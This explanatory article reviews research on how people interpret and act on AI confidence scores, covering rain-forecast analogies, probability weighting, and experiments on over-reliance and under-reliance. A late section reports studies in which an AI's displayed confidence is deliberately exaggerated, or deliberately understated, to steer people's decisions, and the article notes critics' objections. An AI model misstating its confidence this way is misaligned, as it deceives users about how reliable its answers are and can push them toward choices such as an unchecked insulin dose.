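Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence to the forecast to explain what the percentage does and doesn't count. A food app could do the same: "When we show 80%, the dish name is right about 8 times in 10. This doesn't cover the portion size or the amount of carbohydrate."

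*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to learn what a system's confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. It also warns that displaying a value doesn't necessarily help people understand how it relates to a result.

Official explanations can add to the confusion. In 2002, the Dutch weather service's website described a 10–30% chance of rain as "almost nowhere" and a 30–70% chance as "in some places", which encouraged people to read the percentage as an area. Microsoft's two incompatible descriptions of its face-matching score could confuse customers too. Some Italian websites warned against reading the percentage as a time or an area, but most people in Milan still chose one of those interpretations. Many of them had probably never seen the warnings.

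The misreadings made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the meteorologists' meaning would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was at least 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose the time reading and 51% for the region reading. Misreading an AI's percentage could matter more, because a person who thinks the AI has already checked its answer may not check it.

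### Is poor numeracy to blame?

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Low numeracy could make confidence percentages harder to use. For example, the difference between 95% and 99% looks small, but it means 5 wrong answers in 100 instead of 1.

The rain studies suggest that numeracy isn't the main reason people disagree about what the percentage means. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understood the probability but misunderstood the event it referred to. Gigerenzer and colleagues agreed that the probability wasn't the problem. Most of their respondents could restate 30% correctly, as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain, and only a few confused probabilities with odds. Likewise, a statistician who saw "80%" beside a panel of nutrients would understand the percentage but couldn't tell which figure it applied to.

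Numeracy may matter more for how strongly people respond to a percentage once they have decided what it means. Ohio State University researchers ran a trial on this in November 2025. Its registration, *Does Increasing Numeracy Reduce Probability Weighting?*, describes the evidence from earlier research linking numeracy to probability weighting as inconclusive. Probability weighting is the tendency to treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

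The evidence is even thinner for AI confidence. In *Count on it*, Tuckett-Jones argues that UK policy on preparing people for AI has largely overlooked numeracy, which people need to use AI tools critically. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that more numerate people read confidence scores correctly. Neither the survey nor the experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* included a numeracy test.

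### People want the number but rarely ask for it

The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, particularly about health (79%), legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%). The share was lower for everyday questions such as recipes (59%) and lowest for role-playing and games (42%).

Yet asking a chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer, as was comparing several chatbots. People more often looked for information elsewhere online, read the sources the chatbot provided, or looked at what others had said about the topic. Of the 1,000 people, 39 never checked answers and 14 always did.

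These results don't necessarily conflict. People may want a warning about a doubtful answer but not think to request one, or they may distrust a chatbot's assessment of its own answers. Checking another source is also usually more reliable, because many language models are overconfident. The survey covered what people do on their own initiative, so it doesn't show how they react when a percentage appears beside an answer.

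### How far does high confidence change people's impressions?

The experiment tested this with 5,151 US adults, all regular users of generative AI. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions contained a wrong answer, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

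Some people saw no indication of confidence. Others saw "high" or "low" in a small label or a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers assigned these displays at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

People then rated the answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The table pools the four formats that expressed confidence.

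| Version of the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 3.62 |

High confidence raised the average rating by only 0.15 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the high-confidence group would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, counting each tie as half.

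If people had taken the percentages at face value, with 0% at 1 on the scale and 100% at 5, an 85% answer would have scored 4.4 and a 30% answer 2.2, a difference of 2.2 points. The actual difference covers all four formats, but the researchers found no significant sign that the effect of confidence level differed between formats. Even low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale, so people apparently didn't take "30%" to mean that the answer was probably wrong.

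People could also use other cues, such as their own knowledge and how plausible the answer looked. These helped them very little, since they rated right answers only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. The randomly assigned confidence level affected the ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

High confidence didn't make people feel better able to judge the answer either. The high- and low-confidence groups gave almost the same ratings, 3.43 and 3.39, when asked whether the chatbot had given them enough information to evaluate its accuracy.

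#### Percentages drew the least trust

Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages, but the people who saw them in the experiment reported the lowest initial trust in the chatbot. Their trust was significantly lower than that of people who saw "high" or "low" labels (by 0.13 standard deviations) or source icons (by 0.16), but not significantly different from that of people who saw no indicator.

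This comparison is hard to interpret because "30%" and "low confidence" may not express the same amount of doubt. A person might take "low" to mean 50% or 60%, which would make 30% a stronger warning. The result averages over people who saw 85% and people who saw 30%, so the low number alone could explain the lower trust. Lower trust also isn't necessarily bad, since many of the answers were wrong.

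The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but whether the answer was right had a very large effect. On a five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The researchers think a confident mistake looks worse because it breaks the expectation the indicator created, and they suggest chatbots should lean towards stating lower confidence. But high confidence also raised people's first impressions, so their trust may have fallen more because it started higher. Deliberately understating confidence would also worsen calibration.

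The researchers also report that the indicators seemed to work less well for the medical question. People rated medical answers as less accurate overall (3.60, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for the physics problem). But the effect of high confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between topics, so this part of their conclusion is weak.

The participants saw a single screenshot, so the results can't show how people would read the number after using a chatbot for weeks and seeing which answers marked 85% were wrong. They also rated an answer to someone else's question and didn't have to act on it, so their trust ratings may not predict whether they would take the dose.

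### Do people discount a high percentage?

A person can know exactly what a percentage refers to and still give it too little or too much weight. In studies of gambles, people's choices typically follow an inverse-S curve, on which low probabilities count for more than their stated value and high ones for less. A standard formula for such a curve is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight a person gives it. If γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability, and smaller values bend the curve more. Suppose γ is 0.75. For a stated 90%:

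- 0.9^0.75 is 0.924 and 0.1^0.75 is 0.178, which add up to 1.102.
- 1.102 to the power of 1/0.75 is 1.138.
- The weight is 0.924 / 1.138, or about 0.81.

The same calculation gives these weights for other percentages.

| Stated | Weighted like |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

The curve is steepest near the ends. Raising the stated probability from 90% to 99% adds 15 points of weight, while raising it from 30% to 50% adds only 14, even though that increase is more than twice as large.

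The curve describes decision weights, which measure how strongly a probability influences a choice, so it doesn't show that people who see 90% believe the AI is right 81% of the time. Someone who prefers a certain $85 to a 90% chance of $100 may know that they would win 90 times out of 100 but dislike the risk of getting nothing. In the standard formula, that preference can appear as a weight below 0.9 even though the person's belief is accurate.

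The objection has limits, because similar distortions appear even when people aren't choosing between gambles. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) compares explanations of the inverse-S curve using judgements of relative frequency as well as choices and prices. In a frequency task, a person might estimate what share of the dots on a screen are black. So part of the distortion may come from how people represent probabilities. Still, estimating a share of dots is harder than reading a printed "90%".

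The curve comes from research on ordinary probabilities, so people's responses to an AI's confidence may not follow it.

A gamble also has a clear event, such as winning $100, while an AI's percentage often doesn't, and the curve can't show which of the competing meanings a person would choose. The curve also can't explain the small effect in the screenshot experiment, because people who weighted probabilities this way would treat 85% and 30% as if they were 76% and 33%, which are still 43 points apart.

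The formula gives 96% a weight of about 0.9, so a developer could try to compensate by showing about 96% when the true figure is 90%. That would mislead anyone who took the number literally, because answers marked 96% would be wrong 10% of the time instead of 4%.

#### "80% correct" and "20% incorrect"

People can judge the same AI differently depending on whether it is described as "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". The weighting curve alone predicts that the AI will seem slightly better when the description mentions its errors. The curve turns "80% correct" into a weight of 71%, but it turns "20% incorrect" into 25%, which leaves 75% for being correct.

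That prediction covers only the numbers. The word "incorrect" also draws attention to mistakes, and this effect could easily outweigh a 4-point difference and make the AI seem worse. Comparing two AI products is therefore fairer if both descriptions use the same wording. This applies to stated confidence too, since an app could show either "80% sure" or "20% chance of a mistake" for the same photo.

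### What people assume when the AI shows no confidence

Most AI answers come without a percentage, and people then seem to form their own impression of how sure the system is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in seven experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. The final analysis of each experiment included 52 to 113 participants.

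In one study, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices from the same rules, so the two performed equally well and responded equally fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

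The difference remained when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it (57 for the algorithm, 48 for the person). It was smaller when the task was to compare the populations of two countries (63 and 59). There was no significant overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

Participants also thought faster answers were more confident, whether they came from a person or a machine. This is often a sensible guess about people, but a chatbot's speed can depend on the length of the reply or how busy the servers are, so it may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

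Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and infer confidence from that expectation. In their last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident, by 59 to 55. A belief about an AI's overall accuracy can affect how confident each of its answers seems.

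The researchers use "illusion of confidence" to describe people giving machines higher ratings than humans who perform equally well. This doesn't show that people overestimate an AI's chance of being right. In the last experiment, both average ratings were below the algorithms' actual accuracy of 65%, although the slider ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", which isn't a probability scale. In the first experiment, the gap between robot and person was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more choices.

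Outside the laboratory, the expectation may come from a different task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) found that people form a general expectation of an AI's accuracy and revise it cautiously. Someone whose chatbot is good at correcting grammar may therefore assume that it is also good at estimating the carbohydrate in a plate of noodles.

If people already assume that an AI is fairly confident, a low score should change their view more than a high one. A test of a breast-cancer diagnosis system in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) fits this pattern. Low confidence scores significantly reduced trust compared with no score, while high scores made no significant difference. But the two estimated effects weren't very different in size (−0.16 and +0.10), and the participants weren't lay users, so the asymmetry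 may not hold for someone using a food app.

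## Do people decide better when they see the AI's confidence?

People follow an AI more often when it shows high confidence. Their decisions improve only if the confidence is high on answers they should follow and low on those where their own judgement is better. A calibrated percentage doesn't guarantee this. In one experiment, showing one changed which of the AI's answers people trusted but didn't make their final answers more accurate.

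### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers who study decisions rather than impressions usually ask each person to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and confidence, and then let them answer again. For example, someone might think a photo shows pad see ew, then see "pad thai, 80%" from an app. Reliance on the AI is easiest to judge when exactly one of those two answers is right.

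| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

People over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. If a person's initial answer already matches the AI's, their final answer shows little about how much the advice influenced them.

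The design also differs from ordinary use because participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may make them reluctant to change it. Users of a food app normally see its label before they have thought about the dish, so over-reliance could be more common in daily life than in these experiments.

### High confidence on right answers, low on wrong ones

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Each puzzle had five possible answers, and people in a pilot study had solved about 26% of such puzzles alone. The researchers scripted the AI's advice, which was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. Participants read (in Italian) that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, rather than seeing a percentage.

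Fregosi and colleagues called the AI's confidence "calibrated" on 8 puzzles, where the AI was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. They called it "miscalibrated" on 7 others, where the AI was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. The AI was moderately confident on the remaining 5.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on the calibrated puzzles, and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The researchers also scored over-reliance among people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, comparing their odds of ending up wrong with their odds of staying right. The score was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was slightly confident. If these scores are read as simple ratios, roughly 32% of these people gave up a right answer in the first case and 12% in the second.

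Under-reliance varied even more. Among people who were wrong at first and then saw right advice, roughly a third stayed wrong when the AI was highly confident, and about six in seven did when it was slightly confident (the odds of staying wrong versus accepting the advice were about 0.5 and 6).

These results show that people follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice, but the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of confidence. Wrong advice counted as calibrated only when its confidence was low, so comparing calibrated with miscalibrated wrong advice is the same as comparing low-confidence with high-confidence wrong advice. Both comparisons in the paper therefore give exactly 0.14 and 0.46.

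Fregosi and colleagues also use an unusual definition of "calibrated" that applies to single answers. A perfectly calibrated AI gets some answers wrong at 80% confidence, and they would count each of those as miscalibrated if the AI had called 80% "highly confident". Their calibrated puzzles had perfect discrimination (an AUROC of 1), and their miscalibrated puzzles had the reverse (an AUROC of 0). Few real systems are near either extreme. The 18-point difference is therefore mostly evidence that discrimination matters, and it's probably larger than a typical improvement in an AI's stated confidence would produce.

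Part of the difference may also come from the puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice on each, so the calibrated group may have contained puzzles on which a hint helped more. The mix of right and wrong advice in each group also matters, since wrong advice is unlikely to raise accuracy.

Participants rated the AI's usefulness on each puzzle from 1 to 4. High confidence raised the average rating from 1.87 to 2.48, while calibration raised it only from 2.09 to 2.21. A company that chose its confidence display by user ratings could therefore pick an overconfident one.

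#### Knowing where to look

Good discrimination can also help people use limited time. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025) gave 130 people 15 seconds to check 15 photos that an image classifier had labelled as cats or dogs. About three labels on each page were wrong, and each mistake that remained cost the participant 25 cents. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant lower confidence.

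Half the conditions used an ordinary classifier that showed high confidence whether or not it was right. The other half used one trained to be less confident on unfamiliar images, so its yellow borders indicated mistakes more reliably. People who worked with the second classifier more often wrote that they had used the colours, and less often that they had checked every photo by hand. One wrote that they had lost money until they decided to "just focus on the images with the yellow border".

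Meyers and colleagues analysed these comments rather than participants' performance, but they cite related experiments in which the better-calibrated classifier led to higher scores and faster decisions. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so participants were limited by time, and the borders showed them where to spend it. The same would apply to someone reviewing a week of meals in a food log, if they could recognize the mistakes once they looked.

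### Ten points too high or too low

Li and colleagues varied the confidence shown by an AI that was 70% accurate. The 126 participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group, and each percentage was within 15 points of that average. After 10 practice photos, each person judged 30 more and never found out which answers were right.

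Most people didn't notice when the AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of the underconfident AI's users and 26% of the overconfident AI's users answered correctly. Random guessing would have given 33%. Without feedback, they could compare the AI only with their own opinions.

The numbers still affected what they did.

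| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Misuse means switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and disuse means failing to switch to a right one. The disuse rates are high, apparently because they include photos that the person had already judged correctly.

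Underconfidence made people reject correct advice, while overconfidence made them accept more wrong advice but no more correct advice than calibrated confidence did. This makes sense if people compare the AI's confidence with their own. Someone who is 65% sure that a photo shows Chicago will tend to follow an AI that shows 70% and ignore one that shows 60%. Once people accept most of the correct advice, showing a higher number mainly leads them to accept the remaining advice, which includes many mistakes.

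Participants were more accurate with the AI's help than alone, even when its stated confidence was poorly calibrated. They were right on about 65% of the photos without help, so the group shown calibrated confidence probably got about 77% right, better than either the people or the AI alone. The two groups shown poorly calibrated confidence probably got about 72% right.

#### Telling people about the problem

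A second experiment, with another 126 people, tested whether a warning helps. Before the practice photos, participants read that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation and an example. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and how accurate the AI had been.

About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then described it correctly, which is a big improvement. It's more surprising that a quarter still got it wrong, since they had just read the answer.

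The warning didn't significantly improve people's decisions. With the overconfident AI, it lowered the misuse rate from 41% to 32% but raised the disuse rate from 73% to 80%, and accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the warning, compared with 7.2 without it. With the underconfident AI, the gains were 7.0 points with the warning and 6.5 without it.

Participants who saw the warning seem to have trusted the AI less overall instead of adjusting the confidence it displayed. If an AI is overconfident by 10 points, the sensible adjustment is to subtract 10 from its number. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the accuracy of the overconfident AI's answers was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it, although the answers were equally accurate. Trust in the underconfident AI also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, even though the warning had explained that such an AI is right more often than its stated confidence implies.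 People may take any mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a sign of poor quality.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Neither Fregosi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues included a group that saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so their results can't show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) made that comparison in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Their 72 participants used census details such as age, education and occupation to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

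Each participant judged 40 cases, spread evenly over AI confidence levels from 50% to 100%. People who didn't see the confidence switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level. Those who did see it switched much more often when it was above 80%. They trusted the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to the overlap between human and AI mistakes. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, even when it was unsure. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already.

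The overlap matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose a calibrated food app shows 90% confidence for half of its photos and 60% for the other half, so it is right on 75% of them overall. A beginner and an experienced cook each follow the app when it shows 90% and use their own judgement when it shows 60%.

| | Right alone, photos at 90% | Right alone, photos at 60% | Right alone, overall | Right when following only at 90% |
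|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 80% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Cook | 60% | 80% | 70% | 85% |

With the app, the cook does better than either would alone. The beginner does 5 points worse by paying attention to the confidence score than by always following the app. The cook has what researchers call complementary knowledge, meaning that the person is good at cases where the AI is weak.

The cook also needs to know which photos those are, and an app that showed 75% on every photo wouldn't help with that. The cook's own certainty, which may vary from dish to dish, is another possible clue. Even a beginner can be right to overrule the app about a dish they made themselves.

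For some participants, Zhang and colleagues hid marital status, the most informative detail, from the AI to give those people an advantage over it. But the AI's accuracy in a separate test fell only from 84% to 83% without that detail, so the advantage was very small. With only 72 people spread over eight versions of the task, half of whom saw the AI's confidence, the experiment could also easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

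#### When the person knows the answer

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task in which the person knows something the AI doesn't. The person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs. The AI picks each piece from 24 similar ones without seeing the target. The person knows which piece is right but can't see which one the AI has picked.

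The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such games and asked whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. Different groups saw different messages from the AI.

| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
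| With description, and doubt expressed when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |

People who saw the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Expressing doubt about wrong moves helped further, but the researchers had to add that doubt themselves, using the correct answers to know which moves were wrong.

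The last row is closer to what a real product could do. The AI, GPT-4.1, gave a probability for each piece it might choose, and the researchers added the same expressions of doubt whenever those probabilities were widely spread. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). People still responded to the doubt and rejected many more right moves.

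The moves were right 36% of the time. If we count accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one as a good decision, people decided well about 43% of the time with the original message, 56% with the description, 67% with well-placed doubt and 54% with the AI's own doubt. The AI's own doubt therefore did not improve on the description and may have made decisions slightly worse. Participants reacted to recordings and their choices did not affect the game, so people in a live game might behave differently.

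#### When the AI knows better

By contrast, people are usually no better than chance at detecting lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people read statements about car accidents, operations and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a fictitious AI's verdict on a slider from "deceptive" to "truthful", where a position near either end meant high confidence. Participants gave their own verdicts on an identical slider. The AI was 89% accurate for one group and 54% accurate for the other.

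People's changes to the accurate AI's verdicts lowered the AUROC considerably, from 0.90 for the AI alone to 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

People departed furthest from the AI's judgment when it was confident that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people assume others are honest by default and because accusing someone of lying has a social cost. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also departed further from its judgment.

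The finding about confidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the distance between two sliders. Suppose someone ignores the AI and rates every statement 20 points to the truthful side of the middle. That person is 25 points away from a hesitant accusation at 5 points on the deceptive side, but 65 points away from a confident one at 45 points. The distance grows with the AI's confidence even though the person ignores the AI. Participants must have used the AI's advice to some extent to reach an AUROC of 0.76, but a habit of giving moderate, fairly trusting verdicts could explain much of the pattern. The experiment also didn't record a first answer, so it can't show how many people changed their minds.

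The comparison with the AI alone doesn't have this problem. People had little to add in this task, so departing from an accurate AI was more likely to hurt than help, and they still did it when the AI's confidence was high.

### Confidence beside an accuracy figure

Users may see an AI's overall accuracy as well as its confidence in each answer. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested which matters more. Its 1,224 participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. They got advice from an AI whose confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others. The researchers also told each participant that the AI had been either 60% or 90% accurate in an earlier test.

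Before participants had any feedback, high confidence strongly affected how likely they thought the AI was to be right. In the groups whose AI was 55% accurate, people who saw the high-confidence version rated its predictions as 7.2 points more likely to be right. But high confidence had little effect on whether they followed the AI, and none on how much they said they trusted it. Higher stated accuracy raised belief by only 2.7 points, but it also raised reported trust and how often people switched to the AI's prediction.

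Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that stated accuracy affected whether people followed the AI more strongly and more reliably than confidence did. In these groups, however, the two effects on switching were almost the same size, at 0.17 standard deviations for accuracy (95% interval 0.01 to 0.34) and 0.15 for confidence (−0.01 to 0.31). The first interval just excludes zero and the second just includes it, which is poor evidence that the effects differ. The evidence that accuracy matters more was stronger in the second half, after participants learned that the AI had been right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 predictions. This observed accuracy had a larger effect than confidence on every measure except belief in the predictions.

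Rechkemmer and Yin's results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants clearly switched more when confidence was high. The range of confidence each person saw may explain the difference. Zhang's participants saw values from about 50% to 100%, so an answer at 95% stood out from one at 55%, while each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only low numbers or only high ones. Someone whose AI always shows between 80% and 100% has little reason to treat any one answer differently, and may reasonably go by the AI's overall accuracy instead. Many language models give a similarly narrow range of high numbers.

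### After a few confident mistakes

In most of these experiments, people didn't learn whether each piece of advice in the main task was right. Users of real products sometimes do learn this, and a confident mistake can affect how they treat later answers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this effect with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented trivia questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

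Some people saw the AI get questions 11 to 15 all wrong while stating 70% to 100% confidence. The AI then went back to behaving as it had before, but these people bet about 5 cents a question, compared with 7 cents for people who hadn't seen the mistakes. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often (78% of the time, compared with 89%), and their winnings grew by 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2.

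In a follow-up, people won less when the AI made more confident mistakes. Their winnings grew by 5.3 cents a question with no such mistakes, 4.8 with one, 4.0 with five and 2.9 with nine. After nine mistakes, people's judgements were 72% correct up to question 40 and 84% correct after it, so they partly relearned how to use the AI's confidence, but their bets hardly recovered. Confident mistakes on mathematics questions also lowered people's bets on trivia questions, and vice versa.

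Five correct answers that the AI gave with only 10% to 40% confidence also harmed people's bets, though slightly less than its confident mistakes did. Winnings afterwards grew by just 4.2 cents a question.

Some of this caution was reasonable. Participants had just seen five confident answers turn out wrong and, unlike the researchers, couldn't know that the AI had returned to normal. Betting less was sensible, even if it later reduced their winnings.

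This experiment also used "calibrated" in an unusual sense, much as Fregosi and colleagues did. In its normal state, the AI was right 70% of the time and showed confidence of 45% to 85% when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. Every answer above 55% was therefore right, and every answer below 45% was wrong. By the usual definition, this AI was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 27 points. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and people quickly learned to use it. The experiment is better evidence that people can learn from a consistent signal, and do worse when it becomes unreliable, than that the displayed percentages must match accuracy.

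### Should an AI exaggerate its confidence?

Displaying a confidence that matches the AI's accuracy may not lead to the best decisions if people misread well-scaled numbers or have learned to use badly scaled ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They trained a model on data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to adjust the AI's displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In four tasks involving images, text and tables, they found that showing more confidence than the AI had could improve people's final accuracy and confidence.

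Overstating an AI's confidence can improve decisions when people give good advice too little weight. Suppose someone is 70% sure of an answer, and a calibrated AI gives a different answer with 80% confidence. The person should switch, but may treat the AI's 80% as if it were 65% and keep their own answer. If the AI showed 95% instead, the person might treat it as 75% and switch, which would improve their accuracy on average.

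The same change does harm if people already give the advice enough weight, as they seem to have done in the city-photo experiment. Raising the average confidence there from 70% to 80% led people to accept more wrong advice but no more right advice. The change also does harm when the person has knowledge the AI lacks. In the food-app example, displaying 85% instead of 60% could persuade the cook to follow the app on the photos where the cook is more accurate.

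Fregosi and colleagues warn that exaggerating an AI's confidence could worsen over-reliance in high-stakes decisions. Their study didn't directly test this, because its miscalibrated confidence was high on wrong answers and low on right ones. An exaggerated score can still be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Li and colleagues warn that a company could use the same technique to steer users towards choices that benefit the company.

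Vodrahalli and colleagues measured people's final confidence as well as their accuracy. Greater confidence is harmless when the answer is right, but someone who is more confident in a wrong carbohydrate estimate is less likely to check it before taking insulin.

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that their findings don't contradict the case for exaggerating confidence, because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how the effects of exaggeration change over time. If an AI shows 90% confidence on 100 answers and gets 75 right, it makes 25 mistakes, where a calibrated AI would make 10 at that confidence. People who find out about those mistakes may start to discount the AI's advice, and it would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

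## Do words, frequencies or ranges work better than a percentage?

No format has clearly led people to better decisions than a percentage. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" change how much people believe an answer, and people like frequencies such as "180 of 200 people like you". Calorie ranges on menus have helped diners estimate the calories in their lunch, but judging an AI's estimate is a different task.

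### Wording that matches the model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people could judge a model's answers from their wording alone. Each person saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all since superseded, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

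When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-3.5, people's estimates had an ECE of about 0.29, whether or not participants considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence.

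The choice of questions probably made the overestimate larger. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, including many the models were unsure about, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have guessed too high.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Its reply was a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one, or a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was (about 9 words). People's estimates fell clearly with each step down in certainty. They also rose with length, although the long explanations didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the bare statements).

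The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence, such as those where the model's confidence was low and the reply said "I am not sure". In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at identifying wrong answers. This result is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. People who had time to learn that "not sure" was a reliable warning might respond to it more strongly.

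Matched wording didn't improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

The experiments didn't include percentages, so they can't show that words work better. The screenshot experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* did compare labels with percentages and found no significant difference in how much they changed people's accuracy ratings.

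### Do people and models mean the same thing by "likely"?

A word can also mislead because the reader and the model attach different probabilities to it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal tested this in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (*npj Complexity*). According to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the study compared people's numbers for 17 phrases with those of several older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found significant differences for 13 of them. People took "likely" to mean roughly a two-thirds chance, while GPT-4 often put it at about four-fifths. The two agreed closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain". In several cases, GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4 was.

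A word such as "likely" is well calibrated when the answers a model marks with it are right about as often as readers take the word to mean. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% and a reader who takes it to mean 65%. If the model's "likely" answers are right 80% of the time, this reader trusts them too little. If the model is overconfident and they are right only 65% of the time, the two errors cancel and the reader has the correct impression.

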